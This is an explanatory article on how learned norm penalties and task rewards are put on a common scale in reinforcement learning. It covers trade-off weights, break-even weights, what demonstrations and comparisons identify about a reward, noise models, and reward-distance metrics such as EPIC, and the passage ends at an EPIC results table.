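# Putting learned norm penalties and task rewards on one scale

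## Why a learned penalty arrives without a unit

In reinforcement learning, a program called an *agent* acts in an environment, receives numbers called rewards, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. Many agents train on the sum of two rewards. The *task reward*, usually written by a designer, measures progress on the assigned job. The *norm penalty* comes from a model fitted to human behaviour or human judgments, and it turns negative when the agent breaks a norm, for instance by shoving past a pedestrian. Before adding the two, someone has to decide how many task points to subtract for one violation. The human data behind the penalty usually don't determine that number, so whoever chooses it decides how much weight the norm gets, often in a line of code that looks like a tuning detail.

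### Rewards, policies and returns

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the basic vocabulary with the example of a thermostat learning to hold a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat reads the *state* (the temperature), picks an *action* (heater on or off), and receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, such as "on below 70°F, off otherwise." Early in training the policy chooses essentially at random, and trial and error gradually improves it.

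The agent's aim is to maximize its *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish). Many settings discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

At γ = 0.9, a point that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35.

The best policy depends only on how the policies rank by expected return. If the thermostat receives 10 points instead of 1, every return grows tenfold and the ranking stays the same. Very large rewards can disrupt a training algorithm, so engineers rescale them, but this does not change the behaviour they are aiming for. Someone who works with a single reward therefore has little reason to ask what unit it is in.

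### Two ways to learn a reward

Some goals are easier to demonstrate than to write down. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from recordings of someone behaving well and infers a reward function that the behaviour maximizes. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell identified the central problem as degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere belongs to the set, since it makes all behaviour equally good. Multiplying any reward function in the set by ten gives another member. Ng and Russell chose among the candidates with a heuristic that prefers a reward under which the observed policy beats its rivals by a wide margin. Multiplying a reward by ten also widens every margin tenfold, so the heuristic needs a cap on the size of the reward. That cap is a convention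 of the method and does not come from the demonstrator.

The second route starts from comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. They fitted a neural network whose rewards, added up over each clip, predicted the answers. About an hour of such feedback was enough to teach a simulated car to keep pace with traffic. The formula that connects rewards to answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

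$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r(A) is the total reward of clip A. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Reward models for chatbots use the same formula on pairs of written answers. Lambert points out that their training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to every score therefore leaves the fit unchanged.

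The size of the gap between two learned scores measures how predictably raters prefer one option to the other. A gap of 1 means that they pick the better option about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Suppose that nearly all raters prefer a driver who signals to one who does not, and a driver who brakes for a child to one who does not. If they see only those two pairs, the model can learn gaps of about the same size for a missed signal and a struck child. Agreement that something is worse doesn't measure how much worse it is, and neither quantity is in the units of a task reward. Christiano and colleagues also did not keep the fitted scale. They rescaled the learned rewards to zero mean and a constant standard deviation before training on them, a routine step that does no harm when the learned reward is the only one.

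### Learning norms instead of writing them

A designer could avoid some of this by writing the norm penalty by hand. The usual objection is that there are too many norms. In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) give the example of a household robot. Checking that the robot has taken out the rubbish or mopped the floor is fairly simple, but its owners also have an open-ended set of other expectations, such as handling delicate things gently, saving electricity and closing the cupboard doors. People hold such expectations implicitly when they set a goal, as Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) observe in *MORAL*, and engineered reward functions leave them out.

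Even a norm that fits in one line may lose something when it is written as code. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, trained a system to choose what a self-driving car does when a collision is unavoidable. They note that "minimize casualties" is easy to code but misses the context and implicit duties that people consider in such cases. Their raters departed from this rule, favouring self-sacrifice by the car over the lowest casualty count. With only two raters, this is weak evidence about people in general, but it shows that a learned reward can capture a judgment missing from the written rule.

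In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2018) built an early system that added a learned ethical term to a task reward. They worried that an agent rewarded only for getting a drug would rob the pharmacy. They argued that writing out every such case would take too much work, and that the right answer depends on the situation. They proposed learning from records of ordinary human behavior instead, on the assumption that most people behave decently most of the time, whatever their goals.

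Ethics shaping first uses the records to estimate a human policy, which gives how likely a person is to take each action in each state. During training, it compares the agent's policy with this one. The agent receives a penalty when it leans toward an action that people almost never take, and a bonus when it neglects one that people strongly favour. The size of the penalty or bonus is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) multiplied by a constant, c_n for penalties and c_p for bonuses.

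In one test, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten room to fetch milk. It earns 20 points on arrival and loses 1 for each earlier step. The room holds sixteen babies, five of them crying. Walking over a quiet baby hurts it and stepping up to a crying one comforts it, but neither affects the task reward. With shaping, the robot trampled fewer babies and comforted more of them than the simulated humans in its data. In a driving test, the shaped agent hit far fewer injured cats, with no significant change in collisions. Wu and Lin generated the "human" records themselves, using random walks that mostly obeyed rules they had chosen. The tests therefore show that the method can recover a norm planted in the data, but not that it can learn one from real people's behavior.

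The simulated humans in the driving records put avoiding cats ahead of avoiding other cars. The divergence measures how firmly people hold to that habit, but not how many collisions should count as much as hitting one cat, so c_n has to set the habit's weight. Wu and Lin write that the designer uses c_n and c_p to weight the importance of the ethical conditions, and they report the best results they found across settings of the two constants.

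Other learned signals also lack a unit. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) takes its signal from a text classifier trained on *Goofus and Gallant*, an American children's comic in which one boy always misbehaves and the other never does. The classifier outputs its confidence that a description fits one boy or the other. Averaged over several wordings, the action "go south" received a higher non-normative score (0.365) than "beat informant" (0.290). Such scores may sort many actions usefully, but using them as penalty sizes would be absurd, because going south would be penalized more than beating an informant.

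### Adding the two rewards

The simplest way to use a norm penalty is to multiply it by a trade-off weight w and add it to the task reward:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + w \cdot R_{\text{norm}}$$

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a customer along the pavement or by cutting through a stranger's garden. The garden route is quicker and earns 5 more task points, but the norm model scores it −1.

| | Pavement | Garden | Robot's choice |
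|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 5 | 10 | Garden |
| Norm penalty alone | 0 | −1 | Pavement |
| Sum at w = 1 | 5 | 9 | Garden |
| Sum at w = 5 | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Sum at w = 10 | 5 | 0 | Pavement |

Multiplying the task reward or the norm penalty by 10 doesn't change what the robot does when that term is used alone. With the task reward, it still crosses the garden, which scores 100 against 50 for the pavement. With the norm penalty, it still keeps to the pavement, which scores 0 against −10 for the garden. When the original two are added at w = 1, the robot tramples the garden, which scores 9 against 5. If the norm penalty is then multiplied by 10, the robot keeps to the pavement, which scores 5 against 0, even though the new penalty ranks every action as before. If the task reward is also multiplied by 10, the robot crosses the garden again, which scores 90 against 50.

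The *exchange rate* is the amount of task reward that exactly offsets one violation in the combined reward. In the example it is 1 point at w = 1 and 10 points at w = 10. The *break-even weight* is the weight at which the agent is indifferent between violating and complying in a given choice:

$$w^* = \frac{\text{task reward gained by violating}}{\text{norm score lost by violating}} = \frac{5}{1} = 5$$

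The agent violates the norm when the penalty weight is below the break-even weight and complies when it is above. The break-even weight depends on how much reward the agent gains by violating the norm, so it varies from choice to choice. A robot with w = 10 won't cross a garden to save 5 points, but it will to save 12. In longer tasks, the agent compares discounted returns instead of single rewards, so the break-even weight also depends on when the rewards arrive. If the 5 points arrive ten steps after the trespass, at γ = 0.9, they count for about 1.7, and a weight of 2 is enough to keep the robot out.

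When a harmless route loses no task reward, the break-even weight is zero and any positive weight will do. This was probably close to true in Wu and Lin's milk room, which had 48,620 shortest routes, all equally good for the task. Wu and Lin expected some of these routes to avoid the quiet babies while passing the crying ones. A test of this kind can show that the learned term pushes behavior in the right direction, but it hardly tests whether the term is the right size.

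### What a stated weight leaves out

The weight and the scale of the norm penalty act only through their product. For any positive number k,

$$w \cdot R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{w}{k} \cdot (k \cdot R_{\text{norm}})$$

so a weight of 10 on a penalty of −1 trains the same agent as a weight of 0.1 on a penalty of −100. A reader who learns that a system used w = 0.5 has learned nothing about its exchange rate until someone also states what a violation scores. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) describes the practical side of the difficulty: weights are tricky to pick because objectives often come in different units and scales.

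A handwritten penalty can at least be converted into task-reward points. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained agents in Craftax, a survival game, with a 10-point penalty for each harmless animal killed. They tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 10, so with a weight of 1 on the game score, each kill lost the agent between 1 and 100 game points. They estimated that a kill was worth about 2.5 points to the agent, which makes the break-even weight about 0.25. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty was smaller than the gain from a kill, and the agent killed in 76% of episodes, compared with 95% without a penalty. The strictest weights nearly eliminated the killing and lowered the average score from 37 to about 31. In a second scenario, the violation was cutting too much wood, which was worth only about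 1.1 points, so the break-even weight was about 0.11 and a weight of 0.1 was almost enough, though it was far too low for animals.

A penalty with a known unit can still be the wrong size. *NormGym* (2026), a test environment in which agents have to work out an unstated norm, deducts 20 points for a violation and awards 10 for each advance toward the goal. An agent that looks one step ahead and cannot tell which moves violate the norm should advance only if it thinks the chance of a violation is below one half. Agents trained with the penalties often waited, and task success fell as low as 3%. There was also a separate 5-point penalty for collisions, so the norm penalty may not explain all of the waiting.

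Learned penalties make the same problem harder to see. Al Nahian and colleagues warned that the task and normative rewards might differ in scale, that a weighted sum of them would be hard to tune, and that an agent trained with the wrong weights could keep misbehaving. They tried multiplying the task reward by the classifier's score instead. In a simulated post office, where helping a customer meant losing credit for a form, agents trained this way hardly ever helped. Al Nahian and colleagues thought the normative reward was probably too small to make up for the lost credit. Their formula suggests another cause, since the product is zero for any act that earns no task reward, whatever its classifier score.

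The collision system of Mbrice and colleagues adds a learned ethical reward, weighted 0.7, to a base reward for safety constraints, weighted 0.3. Because of these weights, they describe human preferences as the dominant signal. They give the scale only in the training details. Before mixing, the system expresses each learned score in standard deviations from the mean and clips it to the range from −3 to 3. The learned rewards for two actions can therefore differ by at most 4.2 points after weighting. If the base reward favors the other action by more than 14 points before weighting, it will outweigh the learned reward.

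## What demonstrations and comparisons can fix about a reward

Flawless demonstrations leave much more than a reward's scale undetermined. Choices that contain errors can determine the scale, provided someone knows how error-prone the chooser is. People who work with learned rewards often say that human data determine a reward "only up to scale," but this is not true in general, so the designer of a norm penalty will not always have exactly one number left to choose.

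In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which reward functions are consistent with each common kind of data. They assume unlimited data, so more data of the same kind would not remove the ambiguity they find.

### Sorting rewards by the data they produce

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data the source would generate. For demonstrations, f(R) is the demonstrator's policy. For comparisons, it is how a rater would rank pieces of behaviour. Two reward functions belong to the same *equivalence class* if f returns the same data for both, and these classes together form the *invariance partition* of f. With perfect data, a learning algorithm can find the right class but cannot determine which reward function in it is the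 right one.

Each use of a reward also has an invariance partition, which groups together rewards that give the same result in that use. If a designer only wants an optimal policy, for example, any reward with the right optimal policies will do. Data are good enough for a use if all rewards that would produce the same data also give the same result in that use. Many kinds of data pass this test when the use is finding an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from. A norm penalty has a different use, because the designer adds it to a task reward and optimizes the sum.

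### Changes that leave the best behaviour alone

*Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory the additions cancel, except for a term that depends on the starting state:

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

All trajectories from the same start gain or lose the same amount, so the policies keep their ranking. Suppose the delivery robot's garden has a potential of −3, everywhere else has 0, and γ is 0.9. The robot loses 2.7 points when it steps into the garden and gains 3 when it steps out. After one step of discounting, that gain is worth 2.7, which cancels the loss. An engineer reading the learned rewards would see what looks like a trespassing penalty at the garden gate, but it would not affect the robot's route.

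*S′-redistribution* changes how an action's reward depends on the next state s′ without changing the action's expected reward. Suppose a robot that cuts a blind corner bumps into someone one time in ten. A reward of −10 for each bump and a reward of −1 for each corner cut both subtract 1 point per cut corner on average. The first penalizes harm and the second penalizes recklessness, but they lead to the same policy in that environment.

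*Positive linear scaling* multiplies the whole reward by a positive constant. An *optimality-preserving transformation* is any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state, so it includes all the changes above. Formally, it turns R₁ into R₂ if some function Ψ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under R₁. Here Ψ(s) is the best return available from s under the new reward. The inequality sets no lower limit for the other actions, so a slightly inferior action can become a disastrous one, and the worst action can become the second best.

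### What each kind of data determines

Real people don't always choose the best action. The usual model of their errors is the *Boltzmann-rational* policy, which picks better actions more often:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The inverse temperature β says how reliable the person is: near zero the choices are almost random, and at high values the best action nearly always wins. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same formula for a pair of clips, with β set to 1. Skalse and colleagues obtained these results:

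| Data, in unlimited supply | What stays open | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policies | Any optimality-preserving transformation | Open |
| Boltzmann-rational policy, β known | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Fixed |
| Noiseless ranking of trajectory fragments | Scaling, and in some environments any change that preserves zero and the order of the rewards | Open |
| Boltzmann-noisy comparisons of fragments, β known | Only the rewards of impossible transitions | Fixed |
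| Preferences between lotteries over full trajectories | Scaling, shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and the rewards of unreachable transitions | Open |

Optimal demonstrations are a poor source for a norm penalty. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) call the rewards that make the expert's policy optimal the *feasible set*, and point out that these rewards assign different values to all the other policies. A courier who never enters gardens shows that entering them is worse than staying out, but not whether trampling the flower bed is worse than crossing the lawn. The problem is greater if the data are recorded trajectories, because they only loosely constrain the reward in states the expert never visited. A task reward may draw an agent into those states.

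In the rows on comparisons, noisy raters supply more information than perfect ones. A perfect rater always prefers the pavement to the garden, whether the penalty for trespassing is 1 or 1,000, but a noisy rater sometimes picks the garden, and does so less often as the penalty grows. If raters can also compare a single step with no step at all, their choices determine the reward of that step. With β at 1, a rater who prefers "nothing happens" to a trespass 88% of the time assigns the trespass a reward of −2.

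Even a noiseless ranking of outcomes may not be enough to determine a single reward when outcomes are uncertain. If we know only that bumping a pedestrian is worse than trampling a lawn, we can't tell whether a robot should trample the lawn to avoid a one-in-ten chance of a bump. A rater's preferences between lotteries provide the missing information. If the rater finds a trampled lawn and a one-in-ten chance of a bump equally bad, and the reward is zero when neither violation happens, then a bump is ten times as bad as a trampled lawn. This fixes the ratio between the two violations, but not how many task points either is worth.

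### Decision noise as a unit

The fixed scale in the table depends on knowing β. The Boltzmann formula contains β and Q only as a product, and multiplying the reward by c multiplies Q by c. A person with reward R and inverse temperature β therefore behaves exactly like a person with reward cR and inverse temperature β/c. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states that choices determine r/τ but not an unknown τ, where τ = 1/β is the temperature. Interpreting the size of the reward therefore requires a scale from outside the choices.

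When β is unknown, choices determine a reward only in units of decision noise, like the gaps between Bradley-Terry scores. How many task points equal one unit of noise is a separate question.

Algorithms usually set the scale of a learned reward by convention. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) recovers separate rewards for many agents in one environment and sets the temperature to 1 for all of them, so each agent's reward is in units of that agent's own noise. If two commuters care equally about crowding but one chooses more consistently, the consistent one will appear to care more. Peschl and colleagues' MORAL instead divides each learned reward by the expert's return under it.

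*TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) lets the temperature vary and instead rescales every reward to the same overall size. It sorts unlabelled trajectories into groups by reward and by temperature. In records of 79 migrating white storks, the best-fitting model had four kinds of reward and three temperatures. The rescaling removes differences in strength of concern from the rewards. If two groups had the same priorities but one cared twice as much about everything, they would get identical rewards and different temperatures.

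Another common convention assigns a known reward, often zero, to a reference action such as doing nothing. This suits a norm penalty, since compliance can score zero, and it means the reward can no longer be reshaped with a potential. A reference reward of zero does not fix the scale, because zero times any constant is still zero.

### Which ambiguities survive addition

Suppose the designer learns a norm penalty that differs from the true one by potential shaping, and then adds it to the task reward at weight w:

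$$R_{\text{task}} + w\big(R_{\text{norm}} + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big) = \big(R_{\text{task}} + wR_{\text{norm}}\big) + \gamma\, w\Phi(s') - w\Phi(s)$$

The right-hand side is the intended sum, shaped with the potential wΦ. Shaping does not change the optimal policies, so the error is harmless at any weight. S′-redistribution is also harmless because it preserves the expected penalty of every action in every state, and therefore the expected value of the sum.

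Both changes add a term that doesn't affect how policies are ranked, even when a task reward is included. Scaling instead multiplies the penalty, which changes its weight relative to the task reward just as a different w would.

General optimality-preserving transformations can do damage that no choice of weight repairs. Suppose the delivery robot has three routes, and two learned penalties both make the pavement the best of them:

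| | Pavement | Lawn | Flower bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| Penalty A | 0 | −1 | −10 |
| Sum with A at w = 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Penalty B | 0 | −10 | −1 |
| Sum with B at w = 1 | 5 | 0 | 11 |

The robot crosses the lawn under penalty A and the flower bed under penalty B. If A is the true penalty but the designer has learned B, raising its weight will eventually keep the robot on the pavement, but no positive weight will make it choose the lawn over the flower bed. Demonstrations by someone who always keeps to the pavement fit both penalties.

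Work on noisy demonstrators has confirmed that the main ambiguities are the harmless ones, at least when the noise level is known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that even the richest data determine a reward for states and actions only up to shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to general state and action spaces, where the reward is also undetermined in situations that never arise. A designer who knows β could therefore add the learned penalty to a task reward without worrying about the remaining ambiguity.

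The argument requires the agent to have the same discount factor and face the same dynamics as the demonstrator. If the shaping term was built with γ = 0.9 and the agent uses 0.99, the term no longer cancels. The agent receives an extra reward of −0.09Φ(s′) each time it enters state s′, which can be any size because the data place no limit on Φ. S′-redistribution causes a similar problem when the dynamics change. If the blind corner becomes so crowded that the robot bumps into someone half the time, penalizing each bump subtracts an average of 5 points per corner, while penalizing each corner cut still subtracts 1. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that after such a change, however small, the standard kinds of demonstration cannot guarantee even the right optimal policy. This worst-case result shows that some reward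 compatible with the data would fail, but not that an algorithm is likely to pick it.

An unknown scale is harmless if people judge the task and the norm together. A reward learned from choices between whole outcomes, such as arriving late without trespassing or arriving on time by cutting through the garden, already includes the relative weight of the task and the norm. Scaling that reward multiplies both parts equally, so their relative weight stays the same.

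### Reading the exchange rate from varied stakes

Choices between a known task gain and avoiding a violation can show how large the violation's penalty is in task points. Suppose a human courier earns points for fast deliveries and always takes the option they value more, and the designer knows how many points each shortcut through a garden would have earned. Let p be the penalty, in points, that the courier places on trespassing. If the courier always declines a shortcut worth 200 points, then p is more than 200. It could be 201 or a million. More refusals at 200 points would not narrow the range, but a single acceptance at 300 would show that p is at most 300.

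A courier who sometimes gives in provides more information. Under the logistic model, the chance of a violation for a gain of g points is

$$P(\text{violate}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(g - p)}}$$

Suppose the courier trespasses 10% of the time for a gain of 100 and 50% of the time for a gain of 200. An even split means that the gain and the penalty balance, so p is 200. The other rate then gives β:

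$$\beta(100 - 200) = \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx -2.2, \qquad \beta \approx 0.022$$

If the norm model scores a trespass at −1, a trade-off weight of 200 reproduces the courier's exchange rate. The 10% rate alone can't determine p or β, because it fits both a penalty of 120 with β at 0.11 and a penalty of 1,000 with β at 0.0024. Trespass rates at two different stakes are enough to solve for both, and a rate at a third would test the model. For a gain of 300, the model predicts that the courier trespasses 90% of the time.

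The task points serve here as a numeraire, the economists' term for a good used as the unit of value. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) proves that choosing a suitable numeraire fixes a person's utility function up to an added constant. Transport researchers use the same approach to estimate how much money travellers will give up to save time. The noise scale multiplies the time and money coefficients equally, so it cancels in their ratio. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of this field, adds that the stakes must be exogenous, meaning that they must not vary with something unrecorded that also affects the choice. If the most valuable shortcuts also tend to be unwatched, estimates from the courier's choices will understate how bad the courier considers trespassing.

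The estimated penalty also depends on the courier's own standards. The logistic model treats every choice as a noisy expression of one fixed penalty, so a courier who trespasses out of haste and regrets it afterwards lowers the estimate just as much as one who thinks trespassing is fine. A designer who wants the exchange rate that people endorse would need to ask them, or collect choices made under calmer conditions.

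### When the noise model is wrong

The estimate of 200 is fairly robust because it requires only that an indifferent person choose each option half the time. Estimates from rarer violations depend on the exact shape of the curve. Suppose the courier trespasses 1% of the time for 100 points and 10% of the time for 150. The logistic curve gives a penalty of about 196 points, while a curve based on normally distributed noise gives about 211. This gap is small, but it grows as the observed gains get further from the break-even point. A constant rate of inattention would distort the estimate more, because the violations it causes don't depend on the stakes.

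Pooled data can also hide differences between people. If 10% of couriers trespass for 100 points and half do so for 200, each courier may be consistent but mind trespassing more or less than the others. In that case, 200 points is the median courier's penalty, and β measures the spread between people. Distinguishing this spread from inconsistency in each courier's choices requires repeated observations of each person. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, ten actions per person were often too few to place an individual in the right group, even when the training data contained many more individuals.

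Skalse and Abate asked which mistakes about the noise model leave the learned reward usable. For Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, a wrong value of β is the only mistake that always preserves the ranking of policies, because it only scales the reward. An analyst who assumes β is 2 when it is 1 recovers a reward half the true size. This is harmless if the agent optimizes that reward alone, but if the analyst adds it to a task reward, the learned reward gets half the weight it should.

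Their theorem allows the error in β to differ from one reward to another, which matters when a designer learns several norms separately. Suppose people's true β is 0.5 when they decide whether to jump a queue and 2 when they decide whether to shove someone, and the designer assumes 1 for both. The learned penalty for queue-jumping is then half its true size, and the learned penalty for shoving is double. Each penalty still ranks behaviour correctly on its own, but the ratio between them is wrong by a factor of four.

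Other mistakes are worse. An algorithm that assumes perfect demonstrators is not guaranteed to tolerate even a small departure from perfection. With noisy demonstrators, a slightly wrong discount factor or model of the environment can produce a reward far from the true one under STARC, a distance between reward functions that ignores scale. Skalse and Abate also show that a small error in the observed policy can lead to a large error in the reward, but their proof relies on rewards very close to zero everywhere, which they consider unlikely in practice.

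People also may not discount as these models assume. Behavioural research suggests that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt), whereas the usual exponential discounting multiplies it by γᵗ. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) give the example of someone who buys a gym membership (reward −1), works out one step later (−16) and gets the benefits one step after that (+30). With k = 1, the plan looks worthwhile in advance, at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Once the person has joined, working out is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home. Skalse and Abate prove that inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot recover enough about such a person's reward to identify the correct optimal policy. Such a demonstrator may also show one exchange rate when planning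 ahead and a lower one when temptation is close.

### Asking people how much it matters

Researchers can ask people how strongly they prefer one answer to another instead of inferring it from errors. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked five people how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with a better one, and collected more than 25,000 judgments. They also proved that no training method can reliably find the best available model from data that record only which answer won. In their example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another makes small improvements on two prompts. The second model wins two comparisons to one, even though the medical fix is worth 100 and each small improvement is worth 0.2.

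This result rests on different assumptions from the result it appears to contradict, that noisy comparisons fix the scale. Skalse and colleagues assume that raters see each pair many times and that their errors follow the Boltzmann formula exactly. Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets usually contain one comparison per pair, so nobody can measure how often a rater would have chosen differently. They also found that the payments people stated did not follow the distribution that the Bradley-Terry model implies.

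A model trained on the payments predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than a model trained on wins. Some of that advantage was to be expected, since only the first model had seen payments. The payments were also hypothetical. For a norm penalty, the more serious limitation is that Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's answers by their standard deviation to make them comparable. This preserves how much a person values one improvement relative to another, but removes the dollar amounts a designer would need to weigh the penalty against a task reward measured in money.

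Response times are easier to collect. *ResponseRank* (2025) and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) both build on evidence that people decide faster when they prefer one option more strongly. Timing can therefore separate a strong preference from a weak one even if the rater makes the same choice in both cases. To convert that strength into task points, a designer would still need some choices that involve task points.

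### Scale in training that stays near a reference model

Scale can matter even when there is only one reward. In chatbot training, developers commonly start from a *reference model*, π_ref, and subtract a charge for moving away from it. The charge is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Wu and Lin also used, multiplied by a coefficient. Papers usually write this coefficient as β, although it acts as a temperature, the inverse of the β used above, so τ stands for it here. The policy with the highest value of

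$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

has the form

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\tau}$$

for each possible answer y. If the reference model gave every answer the same probability, this would be a Boltzmann choice with inverse temperature 1/τ. The trained model therefore behaves like a noisy chooser, and the ratio of the reward to τ determines how noisy it is.

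Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time and a safe one otherwise, and the safe answer scores 1 point more. At τ = 1, training multiplies the odds of the safe answer by e, about 2.7, so the probability of the harmful answer falls to about 8%. Multiplying the reward by ten, or dividing τ by ten, would instead reduce it to about 0.001%. In ordinary reinforcement learning, multiplying the reward by ten would not change the optimal policy.

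When the reward comes from a Bradley-Terry model, the noise in raters' choices determines how far training shifts the model. A reward gap of 1 point means that raters prefer the safe answer by odds of 2.7 to 1, and at τ = 1 training multiplies the model's own odds by the same factor. Stronger agreement among raters therefore shifts the model further, even if the issue is no more important.

With two rewards, the designer has to set both the exchange rate between them and the overall scale. Suppose the harmful answer earns 2 more task points than the safe one but incurs a penalty of 3, for a net loss of 1. Multiplying both the task reward and the penalty by ten keeps the exchange rate the same but, as before, lowers the share of harmful answers from 8% to 0.001%. If the penalty were 1, the harmful answer would have a net gain of 1, and the same multiplication would raise its share from about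 40% to more than 99.9%.

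## How reward distance metrics treat scale

Researchers who test reward-learning methods often know the true reward because they built the simulation, so they can measure how far the learned reward is from it. The main metrics for this, EPIC, DARD and STARC, are designed to ignore scale. A norm penalty that is ten times too small but otherwise correct therefore has a distance of zero from the true penalty, although adding it to a task reward can produce a very different agent than adding the true penalty would.

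### Why researchers compare rewards directly

The obvious way to check a learned reward is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) calls this the rollout method. It takes a lot of computation, and a bad result may only mean that training failed. A good result can also mislead. Suppose a user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as it should. If someone later blocks the way to A, the agent goes to C, the place the user likes least.

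Comparing two rewards value by value is a poor way to measure how differently they rank policies. Multiplying a reward by ten can change its values a lot without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative have nearly the same values but rank policies in opposite orders. A useful metric has to discard the differences that don't affect behaviour before it measures the rest.

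### Removing shaping and correlating what remains

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, to ignore potential shaping and positive scaling. Its first step, *canonicalization*, replaces each reward with a standard version from which the shaping is gone:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

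Here A is a random action, and S and S′ are random states drawn independently. The first two terms in the expectation estimate the potentials of s′ and s from the average reward for leaving each state, and the last term removes a constant.

The fake trespassing penalty from the shaping example (2.7 points for entering the garden, at γ = 0.9) shows the cancellation. Suppose the only two states are the garden and the pavement, and both are equally likely in the random draws. The average reward for leaving the garden is 1.65, the average for leaving the pavement is −1.35, and the overall average is 0.15. The canonical reward for stepping into the garden is then

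$$-2.7 + 0.9(1.65) - (-1.35) - 0.9(0.15) = 0$$

The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a sample of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*, and turns it into the *Pearson distance*:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. A correlation divides each variable by its standard deviation, which removes the scale of both rewards.

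A small EPIC distance limits the *regret*, which is the return an agent loses by optimizing the wrong reward. If R_A is the true reward and R_B the learned one, Gleave and colleagues prove that

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

where K is larger when the optimal policies use transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. The bound holds even in environments with different dynamics. When R_A is a norm penalty, though, the regret is a loss of norm score for an agent that optimizes nothing else.

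Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in PointMaze, where an agent must steer around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards by four methods, trained new agents on each reward, and scored the agents by the true reward. They then repeated the training with the wall moved, using the same learned rewards. They also wrote a trick reward, Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

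| Reward | EPIC distance (random actions) | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned by IRL, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned by IRL, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

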